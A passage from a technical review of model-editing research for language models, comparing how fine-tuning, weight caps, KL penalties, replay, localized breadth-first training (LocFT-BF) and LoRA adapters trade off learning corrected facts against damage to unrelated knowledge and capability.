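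Small leaks add up over a long sequence of edits. Suppose each of 1,000 edits leaks 1% of a full correction into the question about the London clock tower. The total is about a third of a correction (0.01·√1,000) if the leaks point in random directions and mostly cancel, but ten full corrections if they all point the same way. Edits that share an answer style, such as the terse answers in zsRE, could easily push in a common direction. The same arithmetic applies to leaks into earlier edits, which are also associations stored in the same weights.

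### Overlap and forgetting in language models

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested whether overlap predicts damage in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They first fine-tuned it on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. Accuracy on known facts outside the training data ended at 78%, compared with 96% when they trained on known facts alone. So the damage came from learning new facts, not from further training as such. The formula suggests why training on known facts did less damage, since g(x) is already small for answers the model gives confidently.

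They then invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some names were built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two intermediate sets mixed the two kinds of token. Before training, they used cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) to measure how closely the model's internal vectors for these names resembled its vectors for real cities. Training on 10,000 facts of each kind gave these results.

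| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

At a million facts, performance fell by 39 points with the name-like places and by at most four with the random identifiers. The model learned the new facts fully in both cases, so a difference in learning cannot explain the gap.

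To account for this, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as one large linear memory. In their approximation, the chance of forgetting a fact depends on

m / (α·√(S/d))

where m is the lead of the right answer over its closest rival before training, S is the sum of squared overlaps between the fact's key and all the new keys, and d is the number of dimensions. A smaller ratio means more forgetting, so facts with a small lead should go first. In the first experiment they did. Accuracy fell by about 13 points on facts that the model had known reliably and by 21 points on facts that it had known only under some prompts.

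The theory predicts the order of the four conditions but not the size of the losses. Training on the names with a similarity of 0.45 did little harm, even though that is well above the similarity of 0 between perpendicular vectors. Training also changes the keys, which the linear example holds fixed. In a middle layer, the vectors for known places drifted by about 11% during training on name-like places and by 5% during training on random identifiers.

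Other experiments compare gradients directly. Multiplying the first formula by g(x′)ᵀ gives the change in the loss on x′:

ΔL(x′) ≈ −α · ∇L(x′)·∇L(x)

When the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, and training on x raises the loss on x′. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports testing this on Qwen2.5 1.5B by ranking the questions with negative products by size and splitting them into thirds. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model forgot 137 questions in the third with the most negative products and four in the third with the least negative. On a medical exam, the difference was smaller, with 113 questions forgotten in the first group and 37 in the second.

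In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), researchers froze the components that two tasks share and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. For every model and pair of tasks, performance on the second task was between 2% and 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the gain may come from training fewer weights. Sharing components can also help the second task. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Yelp reviews raised its performance on the sentiment of film reviews by 47%.

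Ren and Sutherland measured how fine-tuning on some questions changes a model's answers to others. They fine-tuned models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 prompts and repeatedly checked the probability of different responses to 500 of them. An answer to one training question kept becoming more probable as a response to unrelated training questions. Equally fluent answers from outside the training set became slightly more probable at first, then less probable. This would explain one kind of hallucination after fine-tuning, in which a model answers one question with material from another.

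### How far the formula reaches

The formula describes one small training step, but fine-tuning takes many. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one input on others stays fairly stable during training, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports this in the handwritten-digit example. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested the first-order approach in a harder case, language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They trained small added modules instead of all the weights. In some runs, they taught a model 256 false CounterFact statements while tracking 64 true facts about other subjects.

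For small weight changes, the first-order predictions were very accurate, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But five predictions, all registered in advance, were wrong about which facts a whole training run would erase. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which the first-order predictions had been tested.

Su and Zhang had more success identifying safe facts. For some facts, the model's sensitivity to nudges changed too little during a run to put another answer ahead of the right one. The model never forgot any of these facts in 44,976 combinations of a fact and a run. However, they made up only 31% of the facts, and most of the others survived as well. The derivation therefore explains why damage occurs but cannot be used to forecast how much a given run will cause.

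### Catastrophic forgetting and the weight cap

Catastrophic forgetting is the extreme case, in which a network loses most of what it had learned when it trains on something new. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) reproduce it in *Forgetting in Language Models* by training a transformer with two million weights on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. After each new task, the model's accuracy on the earlier ones had collapsed.

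Zhu, Rawat and colleagues gave an early demonstration of interference in model editing in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020). They trained BERT-Base, a model with 110 million weights that fills in missing words, on T-REx, a collection of 34,039 facts from Wikipedia. The model then answered 50.5% of the facts correctly. Next, they changed 32 facts by fine-tuning only the last layer on sentences with new answers. Tests with different wording showed that the model had learned 82.5% of the changes, but its accuracy on the other facts fell to 1.1%.

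Their remedy was to cap the movement of every weight:

|θ_i − θ_i⁰| ≤ δ for every weight i

where θ_i⁰ is the weight's original value. After each training step, they moved any weight that had crossed the limit back to it. With the cap, the last layer learned 77.8% of the changes, and accuracy on the other facts was 43.4%. They had picked the δ with the best average of the two accuracies, so these figures show the cap at its best. A version of BERT-Base without the extra training on T-REx, edited in its first layer, shows the trade-off.

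| Cap δ | Accuracy on 32 changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 28.9% |
| 0.001 | 15.6% | 27.8% |
| 0.002 | 58.1% | 23.5% |
| 0.004 | 71.3% | 17.7% |
| No cap | 75.0% | 0.3% |

No setting achieved a high success rate without damaging other knowledge. The cap also protected other facts less as edits accumulated. When Zhu and colleagues changed 512 facts in the model trained on T-REx, accuracy on the rest fell from 50.5% to 21.1% in the best of the single layers they compared.

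Meng and colleagues compared their own editor with fine-tuning, both with and without this cap, on larger models that generate text. For fine-tuning, they trained one layer on one CounterFact statement at a time. The reliability and generality figures below are the shares of prompts on which the new answer was more probable than the true one.

| Model and method | Reliability | Generality | Neighbourhood score |
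|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned with cap | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned with cap | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |

The cap restored most of the neighbourhood score and roughly halved generality, as expected from the shared overlap term. After a capped edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote in one passage that he had worked with others on vaccines. Given a different opening, it still described him as the discoverer of radium. These results come from small, old models and one way of fine-tuning them.

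### Why a small weight change can have a large effect

A cap treats all weights alike, although the model's output is far more sensitive to some than to others. In the invented example of Grete Stern's country of birth, Germany had a probability of 0.50 and Argentina 0.20, so the gap between their scores is ln(0.50/0.20) = 0.92. If raising one weight by 1 would widen the gap by 0.1, raising it by 0.1 widens the gap by only 0.01, which no user would notice. If raising a second weight by 1 would narrow the gap by 10, raising it by 0.1 narrows the gap by 1.0, which is enough to change the model's answer to Argentina.

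Many tiny changes can have the same effect. If a million weights each move by 0.001, and each narrows the gap by 0.001 per unit it moves, the gap again narrows by 1.0 in total. Each change is within the tightest cap in the BERT-Base results table.

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2016, allows for differences in sensitivity. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

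(λ/2) · Σ_i F_i·(θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

F_i is the average squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to weight i, measured on old examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the Grete Stern example, the second weight's F would be about 10,000 times as large as the first's, so training would change the second weight very little.

But the penalty has a separate term for each weight, so it doesn't account for how changes to different weights combine. Suppose the aim is to protect the output at the key (4, 3), where the squared derivatives are 16 and 9. A weight change of (3, 4) shifts that output by 24, and a change of (−3, 4) doesn't shift it, yet the sum in the penalty is 16·9 + 9·16 = 288 for both. The method also needs examples of the behaviour to protect, and few developers have a model's original training data. Zhu and colleagues tried an approximate penalty based on the same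 kind of sensitivity, and it did no better than their cap.

Editors can instead account for how weights act together. The smallest correction changes W along the key k. Meng and colleagues' editor, ROME, changes it along C⁻¹k, where C summarises the keys that reach the layer on a sample of Wikipedia text. If keys like (4, 3) were very common in that sample and keys like (4, −3) were rare, ROME's change would be close to the (−3/7, 4/7) from the earlier example, which preserves the output for the common key but alters it for the rare one.

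Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, extend the idea from one layer's output to the loss of the whole model. For a small weight change Δ, they approximate the harm to performance on a reference dataset as

½ · Δᵀ G Δ, with G = average of J(x)ᵀ H(x) J(x)

Here H describes how sharply the loss curves as the scores change. Before each step, CrispEdit removes the parts of the edit's gradient that lie along the most sensitive directions of G. The reported loss of capability was below 1% on average. This figure measures capability retention, and G is an average over the reference data, so an edit could have little effect on the average and still alter individual facts.

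### Penalising changed outputs

A KL penalty restricts the model's outputs instead of its weights. Developers choose a set of inputs, record the original model's probabilities on them, and add to the loss

λ · average of D_KL(original probabilities, new probabilities)

Kaplan and colleagues compared such a KL penalty with several restrictions on the weights. They computed the penalty on the training questions themselves, relative to a copy of the model that had learned only the question format. It cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Accuracy on known facts was 91% with the KL penalty and 78% to 84% with the weight restrictions, which included elastic weight consolidation and a penalty on squared weight changes.

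The protection is direct only for inputs in the chosen set. In the linear example, holding the output at (4, 3) fixed changed the output at (4, −3) by −3.43. Unwanted changes are usually less severe in real models, because outputs for similar inputs tend to change together and a broad sample can cover many of those inputs. But some drift can remain. In the fine-tuning runs of Jeong and colleagues, extra penalties greatly reduced the change on unrelated prompts but did not eliminate it.

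### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. Each step then also trains the model to keep its old answers, which can offset interference from the new ones. Zhu and colleagues filled half of every batch with unchanged facts, in addition to using their cap. With 32 edits to the last layer, replay raised accuracy on the other facts from 43.4% to 46.5% but lowered accuracy on the edits from 77.8% to 74.3%. With 512 edits to the first layer, it lowered accuracy on the other facts from 21.1% to 18.5%. Their training went through the edited facts ten times but covered only about a tenth of the old ones, so the edits still had the larger effect.

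Language models can also generate their own replay data. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it wrote passages resembling its original training data, such as the start of a medical abstract or a Python program. They then fine-tuned the model on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, with a KL penalty on these passages. The penalty prevented almost all of the drop in accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Text from another model's training data worked equally well with the KL penalty. But when they trained on this text with the ordinary loss, the model forgot more than it did without any replay. A likely reason is that the ordinary loss made it learn an unfamiliar kind of text, while the KL penalty only discouraged changes to its predictions.

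As with CrispEdit, the three tests measure capability retention, so these results do not establish locality.

Replay also fails if the model has no capacity left for new information. Marek and colleagues trained two small models mainly on English, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty. The first had been trained on 20 tokens per weight, and it improved in Spanish without losing English. The second had only six million weights and had been trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, and it lost some English with every gain in Spanish. A few thousand corrections are unlikely to use up a larger model's capacity. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned a million facts about places with random identifiers and lost at most four points on its existing knowledge, so overlap is a more likely cause of editing damage than a shortage of capacity.

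## How much damage comes from the way fine-tuning is run

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (ICLR 2026), Yang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning's poor record comes from training on one correction at a time. They summed up the result in slides from April 2026 as "Wrong pipeline, wrong conclusion." If they are right, much of the damage is avoidable, and the case for patches loses one of its premises.

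### Two ways to order the training

Depth-first training treats the corrections as a queue.

1. Take gradient steps on the first correction alone until the model gives the desired answer or reaches a step limit.
2. Do the same for the second correction, starting from the weights that the first one left behind.
3. Continue to the end of the queue without returning to any earlier correction.

Breadth-first training, the normal way to fine-tune a model for other purposes, treats them as a dataset.

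1. Shuffle all the corrections and split them into small groups, called mini-batches.
2. Take one gradient step on the average loss of each mini-batch in turn. A full pass over the corrections is an epoch.
3. Reshuffle and repeat for a fixed number of epochs.

The linear example with keys (3, 4) and (4, 3) shows why the order matters. Making each edit once, as in depth-first training, left only 8% of the first correction. If training instead alternated between the two edits, the shortfall at (3, 4) would be multiplied by 0.96², or about 0.92, on every pass. The first correction would be 87% complete after 25 passes and 98% complete after 50, with the second still intact.

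The result would approach the one change that satisfies both edits, with the same side effect on (4, −3) as before. Repeated passes make the corrections compatible with one another but don't protect anything outside the training set.

### Changing only the order

Yang and colleagues first switched from depth-first to breadth-first training and kept everything else fixed, including a batch size of one. They made 1,000 edits at a time. Their main baseline, FT-M, trains one feed-forward matrix with a loss on the whole answer. Each pair of figures in the table shows the depth-first result, then the breadth-first result.

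| Model and dataset | Reliability | Generality | Capability | Capability before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 75.3% → 99.7% | 67.2% → 91.8% | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 80.0% → 99.9% | 52.6% → 75.1% | 29.9 → 30.9 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B, zsRE | 41.1% → 100% | 24.6% → 83.5% | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Mistral-7B, CounterFact | 59.7% → 99.9% | 25.6% → 59.1% | 16.9 → 20.5 | 44.8 |
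| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 58.7% → 99.8% | 34.6% → 77.6% | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 67.7% → 99.9% | 25.6% → 35.4% | 32.6 → 33.2 | 58.5 |

The new order fixed reliability in all six cases. To find out why, Yang and colleagues split the 1,000 zsRE corrections into five groups and tracked each group during training on Llama. After depth-first training, the model gave the desired answer for 96% of the newest group but only 51% of the oldest, with the other groups in between. So the model had learned the early corrections and then lost them. After five epochs of breadth-first training, it gave the desired answer for 97% to 99% of each group.

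The order mattered much less for capability. Changing the order recovered 11 of the 29 points that Llama had lost on zsRE, and one of 27 on CounterFact. Mistral's capability on zsRE fell slightly further.

The new order helped some kinds of fine-tuning much more than others. The reliability of AdaLoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights, rose from 3.8% to 90.5% on Llama with zsRE. FT-L stayed at zero because its loss covers only one token of the answer. RoseLoRA, which allows very few weights to change, reached 1.0%.

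Ikram and colleagues found a larger effect on capability. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 zsRE corrections, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 73.5% to 50.0% if they used all the corrections together, and to 6.5% if they used them in sequence.

However, the order of edits cannot explain damage from a single edit, such as the drop in neighbourhood score that Meng and colleagues measured on GPT-2 XL, because there are no later edits to cause it. Training too long on one example may have contributed to that drop.

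### Larger batches

The second change was to average the gradients of B corrections before each step:

θ_new = θ − α · (1/B) · Σ ∇L_i(θ)

where L_i is the loss on correction i. The parts of the gradients that the corrections share add up, while the parts peculiar to one question partly cancel. Yang and colleagues argue that steps on single corrections are erratic and destabilise the model. With larger batches, FT-M kept more capability than AdaLoRA, which had scored 49.9 with a batch size of one and gained only a little from larger batches.

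The experiment doesn't prove that erratic steps were the cause, because larger batches also mean fewer steps. Jeong and colleagues re-ran the final method on 3,000 corrections with batches of 100 and 25 epochs, which makes 750 steps. The depth-first baseline, at up to 25 steps per correction, could take 75,000. A model trained for a hundredth as many steps at the same learning rate may stay closer to its original weights.

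Larger batches had a cost too. They lowered generality, slightly for FT-M and more for AdaLoRA.

### Which weights to train

Model-editing researchers had usually trained the layers where methods such as ROME locate facts. Yang and colleagues instead tried 160 locations in Llama, one at a time. In each of its 32 layers, they separately trained five sets of weights: the whole layer, the attention weights, the feed-forward weights, the feed-forward up-projection (which helps compute the activations), and the feed-forward down-projection (the value matrix V). They did the same for Mistral and Qwen.

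Since almost every location could learn the corrections, the choice depended on side effects. Training a whole layer or a whole feed-forward block gave better generality than training one matrix, and early layers (about 3 to 8) gave the best generality. Training one matrix preserved more capability, especially in later layers. Yang and colleagues prioritized capability, reasoning that developers can improve generality by adding rewordings to the training data. They chose the value matrix of layer 22 for Llama, the value matrix of layer 6 for Qwen, and all of layer 23 for Mistral.

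They left full-parameter training out of this search because it had performed poorly and disrupted general capabilities. An appendix gives figures for 3,000 breadth-first edits in LlamaFactory, a standard training library.

| Capability after editing | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 57.3 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| All weights, zsRE | 40.4 | 16.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen location only, zsRE | 56.0 | 41.4 | 60.8 |
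| All weights, CounterFact | 31.5 | 15.6 | 53.5 |
| Chosen location only, CounterFact | 56.6 | 41.7 | 59.3 |

Breadth-first training in mini-batches was therefore not enough to protect Llama or Mistral when all their weights could change. Qwen lost nothing on zsRE and five points on CounterFact, so Yang and colleagues' claim that full fine-tuning is too destructive for practical editing is too broad. Full fine-tuning also had the best generality. On zsRE, Llama gave the new answer to 88% of rewordings after full fine-tuning, compared with 79% when only the chosen matrix changed.

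The best layers to train seem to depend on the model and the material. Ramnauth and Scassellati used low-rank adapters to teach Llama-3.1-8B invented facts. Adapters in all layers scored 89.6% on learning the facts and 82.0% on applying them in new contexts. Adapters in late layers scored 52.1% and 63.1%, and those in early layers 32.4% and 20.4%. The late adapters were also 23.8 points better than the full set at withholding the new fact where it did not apply. But when the material was new words, early adapters learned almost as well as the full set and were better at withholding the words where they did not apply.

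In all five models that Ramnauth and Scassellati tested, fine-tuning late layers carried facts over better than fine-tuning early layers. This conflicts with the high generality that Yang and colleagues found in early layers. One difference is that Yang and colleagues trained existing weights at a single location, while Ramnauth and Scassellati spread adapters over a quarter of the network. Ramnauth and Scassellati also used only synthetic tasks and did not test unrelated skills, so their results provide little evidence about wider damage.

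Other results suggest a similar trade-off but do not agree on which part of the model to train. *Behemoth* (2026) reports that, in experiments on synthetic facts, training only attention weights tended to preserve more of the remaining facts than training feed-forward weights, even at the same rate of successful edits. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) tests training a single layer, using six different layers and three learning rates. The best setting learned new material but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all three text collections.

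### LocFT-BF at 3,000 and 100,000 edits

LocFT-BF (localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline) combines all three changes: breadth-first order, mini-batches and one chosen location. Yang and colleagues compared it with other editors on 3,000 corrections. The edited models generated answers freely, and a second language model judged them. For every editor, the researchers also ended the training answers with a special token that teaches the model to stop.

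| Llama-3-8B, 3,000 zsRE edits | Reliability | Generality | Capability | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 57.26 | – |
| LocFT-BF | 98.97% | 75.83% | 57.04 | 0.27 |
| RLEdit | 66.67% | 59.40% | 57.41 | 0.58 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.50% | 40.57% | 54.71 | 12.31 |
| UltraEdit | 34.93% | 22.67% | 55.93 | 0.22 |
| WISE | 4.17% | 3.50% | not given | 14.42 |

RLEdit trains a second network to predict the weight changes. WISE, the only patch in the table, did better elsewhere but did not exceed 38% reliability in any of the nine combinations of three models and three datasets. LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine, beating the runner-up by an average of 34 points.

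The comparison with WISE covers only whether the edits took effect. WISE may well have left the model's other abilities intact, but there is no capability score to confirm this. The results show that a patch doesn't always correct answers better than fine-tuning does, but they don't establish that fine-tuning is as safe for the model's other abilities.

LocFT-BF's settings may also have given it some advantage, because Yang and colleagues chose its locations using zsRE corrections and three of the five tests in the capability score. But the method also worked without a new search for locations. After 930 medical corrections, reliability was 98% on all three models, and Llama's capability was 56.9. On a Qwen model of a different design, in which only some of the weights process each token, 1,000 QAEdit corrections at a default location had 96.3% reliability and lowered capability from 47.1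 to 45.6.

The largest test applied 100,000 zsRE corrections to Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Reliability was 99.80% and generality was 57.60%. Capability fell by 2.3 points, from 64.84 before editing to 62.54. Such a small loss after so many edits is hard to reconcile with the claim that fine-tuning inevitably ruins a model's general skills.

### What happened when others ran it

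Two other groups have re-run LocFT-BF, with mixed results. Ikram and colleagues confirmed that it preserves general skills. After 3,000 zsRE edits, Llama scored 69.5% on MMLU, the same as before editing, and 75.5% on school mathematics, two points higher. But they found much lower reliability, which was 69.5% when a short question-answering context came before the question and 25.2% without it.

Jeong and colleagues used the official code and measured 99.8% reliability under free generation on 500 CounterFact prompts. They cut each answer at the first full stop or line break, which removes anything false that the model adds afterwards. Part of the disagreement could therefore arise because the model doesn't stop cleanly, though the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

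The groups also disagree about how many edits fine-tuning can handle. Ikram and colleagues report a significant drop between 3,000 and 10,000 zsRE edits and attribute it to the limited capacity of a single layer. Yet Yang and colleagues reached near-perfect reliability at 100,000 edits on models with seven and eight billion weights, and Jeong and colleagues still measured around 90% at 150,000 under teacher forcing. These results make it unlikely that capacity runs out at 10,000 edits.

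On CounterFact, studies disagree about how well LocFT-BF preserves capability. Yang and colleagues report a score of 57.13 for Llama after 3,000 edits, almost the same as before. In the re-run by Jeong and colleagues, the score fell from 62.11 to 41.92. The LlamaFactory version and the tests by Ikram and colleagues both fit Yang and colleagues' result better, but the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. The evidence that LocFT-BF preserves capability is therefore stronger for zsRE than for CounterFact.

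### What the capability score misses

Yang and colleagues replaced locality with capability because they consider capability a more direct and rigorous test of whether an edit disturbs unrelated knowledge. The re-run by Jeong and colleagues undermines that choice. They measured locality for both depth-first FT-M and LocFT-BF, and also tested their own method, KLOD, which changes only the loss.

| Unrelated top predictions unchanged after 3,000 edits | Depth-first FT-M | LocFT-BF | KLOD |
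|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 8.1% | 51.2% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 0.7% | 1.9% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 6.7% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 0.5% | 8.1% | 29.5% |

On Llama, FT-M and LocFT-BF trained the same kind of matrix in neighbouring layers at the same learning rate, so the differences between their results come mostly from training order and batch size. With zsRE, capability fell to 30.1 after FT-M's depth-first training. LocFT-BF avoided all of that loss, but only 47% of the loss of locality. With CounterFact, it avoided about a third of the capability loss and almost none of the locality loss.

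Over three training runs with different random seeds, LocFT-BF's locality on Llama averaged 51.2% on zsRE and 1.9% on CounterFact and varied very little, so chance does not explain the low figures. Locality was also low when the edits were true. After 3,000 corrections from WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to Wikipedia facts, it was 35.2%, while capability stayed within 0.3 points of the original. On zsRE, locality fell as the number of edits grew, to roughly 30% after 150,000.

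Even if some of these changes affect only the style of the answers, a developer who wants tested behaviour to stay the same could not rely on an unchanged capability score.

### Protecting what the corrections leave out

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, had already fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact corrections at once, mostly through low-rank adapters, adding one improvement at a time. They found that training on the corrections together did not protect neighbouring facts.

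| GPT-J, 10,000 CounterFact edits | Reliability | Generality | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Loss on the whole statement | 79.6% | 58.5% | 36.8% |
| Loss on the new answer only | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| Also with random text before the edits | 100% | 92.5% | 38.0% |
| Also with unedited facts | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% |
| MEMIT, for comparison | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

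Each edit came with 15 versions with random text in front and 20 random facts that should stay the same, for 360,000 training examples in all. Training on these unchanged facts restored most of the neighbourhood score. In the linear example, this is like adding (4, −3) to the training set with its old output. When Gangadhar and Stratos trained only layers 3 to 5, without adapters, the score rose further, to 80.2%, close to the unedited model's.

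But their generated text got much worse. Fluency, a score that falls when text becomes repetitive, dropped from 622 to 352, and similarity to reference passages dropped from 29.4 to 5.2. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text alongside the facts brought these back to 609 and 29.2 but slightly lowered the editing score. Each addition mostly protected the kind of text it contained. Gangadhar and Stratos acknowledge that they did not preserve general capabilities, which LocFT-BF largely did.

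KLOD protects other behaviour through the loss instead of through extra facts. The usual loss falls as the probability of "Horacio Coppola" rises, regardless of what happens to the probabilities of all other answers. KLOD makes three changes.

- It stops pushing a token of the new answer once its probability reaches 85%.
- It sets that token aside and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the others.
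- It penalises changes in the model's predictions within the question itself.

The first change did little alone, and the two penalties produced most of the gain. With the same layer, order and batch size as LocFT-BF, KLOD raised locality from 51% to 86% on zsRE and from 2% to 45% on CounterFact. So part of the damage that remained under LocFT-BF also came from the training setup, in this case the choice of loss. But even with KLOD, more than half of the unrelated predictions on CounterFact still changed.

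The protection can reduce generality, but it doesn't always. On Llama with CounterFact, KLOD's edits carried over to 47.4% of rewordings, compared with 55.8% for LocFT-BF. A higher probability threshold raised generality to 62.4% but lowered locality to 19.5%. On Qwen, KLOD did better than LocFT-BF on both generality and locality.

### Weak generality

An edit is of limited use if the model gives the new answer only to the original wording. With LocFT-BF, generality, or success on reworded prompts, fell as models and edit sets grew. After 1,000 zsRE edits, it was 83% on the seven-billion-weight Qwen and 65% or 68% on the 72-billion-weight version, depending on the layer. After 100,000 edits, it fell to 58% on the larger model. On CounterFact, generality was only 33% on Llama, 40% on Mistral and 12% on Qwen, even after just 3,000 edits.

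Yang and colleagues reply that the CounterFact test is unusual. In their experiments, its "rewordings" are the original prompts with irrelevant text in front, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit train on such prompts. When LocFT-BF also trained on five such versions of each edit, its generality rose to 51% on Llama, 50% on Mistral and 45% on Qwen, with almost no change in capability. This is a fair answer to the comparison with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but weaker evidence about real users, who are more likely to rephrase a question than to put random text before it. Yang and colleagues suggest that extra training data would also help at 100,000 edits, but give no results for this.

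Small details of the training code can matter as much as extra data. The LlamaFactory version of LocFT-BF, without added prompts, reached 72% generality on Llama with CounterFact, more than twice the original 33%. Yang and colleagues suggest that averaging the loss over tokens instead of examples contributed to the difference. A low generality score from one implementation is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning itself is limited.

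Limiting side effects tends to make edits narrower, even in other kinds of language model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports results from constrained fine-tuning of LLaDA, a model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA learned 99% of CounterFact edits, but only 28% carried over to rewordings.

### Corrections that arrive one at a time

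Breadth-first training needs all the corrections at the start. One could therefore object that LocFT-BF solves an easier problem than sequential editing, since it never has to preserve an old correction without further training on it.

Yang and colleagues reply that a developer can add an urgent correction to all the earlier ones and start a new training run at once. If the corrections are not urgent, the developer can collect them and train on them in groups. They argue that both options are practical because the runs are short.

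Computing time depends heavily on how often the developer retrains. At 0.27 seconds per edit, a single run over 3,000 corrections takes about 14 minutes. Retraining on all the corrections so far after each new one would take about 14 days in total, while doing so after every 100 would take about three and a half hours. Most factual updates can reasonably wait for the next group, but even 14 minutes may be too long for a harmful answer that has to stop immediately.

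Ikram and colleagues point out that storing every correction can be impractical when the sequence is long and undesirable when the corrections contain private information. Their method, CrispEdit-Seq, trains on one group of corrections at a time. After each group, it adds the directions that would disturb the new edits to those that CrispEdit already avoids, so the developer does not need to keep the old corrections.

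After 3,000 zsRE edits, CrispEdit-Seq had a reliability of 71.1% with a question-answering context and 72.8% without one, and it scored 74.0% on school mathematics. Plain fine-tuning in sequence had a reliability of 3.6% with the context. Ikram and colleagues call their method depth-first and present it as a challenge to the view that fine-tuning is unsuited to sequential editing. The method applies corrections in groups, so these results do not cover the strictest case, in which each correction takes effect as soon as it arrives.

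## Small adapters that are always active

One premise behind patches is that freezing a model's weights and adding a few new ones is enough to prevent damage. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), one of the most popular kinds of adapter, is a good test of this because it freezes every original weight and has no gate, so it acts on every input.

### What LoRA adds to a layer

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the method as a cheap substitute for fine-tuning. Take a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a second term:

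h = Wx + BAx

A is a short, wide matrix with r rows, and B is a tall, narrow one with r columns, where r is the adapter's rank. If x and the output each have 4,096 entries and r is 16, A reduces x to 16 numbers and B expands them to 4,096. Together, A and B hold 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the nearly 17 million in W. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first the adapter changes nothing.

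With r = 1, A is a single row a, B is a single column b, and the adapter adds

b·(a·x)

to the layer's output. The vector b is the same for every input, and only its multiplier a·x varies. Such an adapter could push the output towards "Horacio Coppola" strongly for some questions and weakly for others. To push other questions independently towards "1859", it would need a second column in B. Rank therefore limits how many independent kinds of change an adapter can make in a layer.

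An adapter's low rank does not limit which inputs it affects. The adapter leaves the output for an input x unchanged only if Ax = 0, meaning x is perpendicular to every row of A. In the linear example, the smallest correction for the key (3, 4) was e·kᵀ/|k|², a column times a row. A rank-1 adapter with b = e and a = (0.12, 0.16) reproduces that correction exactly, including the 96% that leaks to the key (4, 3), so low rank does not reduce the leak here.

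Real layers have far more dimensions in which inputs can vary without affecting the adapter. With 4,096 dimensions and a rank of 16, inputs can vary along 4,080 dimensions without changing Ax. But Ax is zero only if the input lies entirely within those dimensions. A random vector would typically have about 6% of its length along the rows of A, and the inputs to a language model are much more alike than random vectors. In the experiment of Kaplan and colleagues, even places named with random identifiers overlapped considerably with real cities. Training also adds multiples of the training inputs to the rows of A, so A comes to respond to whatever those inputs share, such as the form of a short factual question.

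In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for doubting that LoRA solves interference: its update applies to the internal vectors of all tokens. Gangadhar and Stratos's results fit this account. Their edits to GPT-J, made mostly through low-rank adapters, badly damaged neighbouring facts unless the training data also included unedited facts.

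### What freezing guarantees

Freezing does guarantee that a developer can undo the change. Once the adapter is removed, the model computes Wx with the original W, so every answer is the same as before. Some developers merge the adapter into the model by storing W + BA as a single matrix, which saves computation. Hu and colleagues point out that developers can still recover W by subtracting BA.

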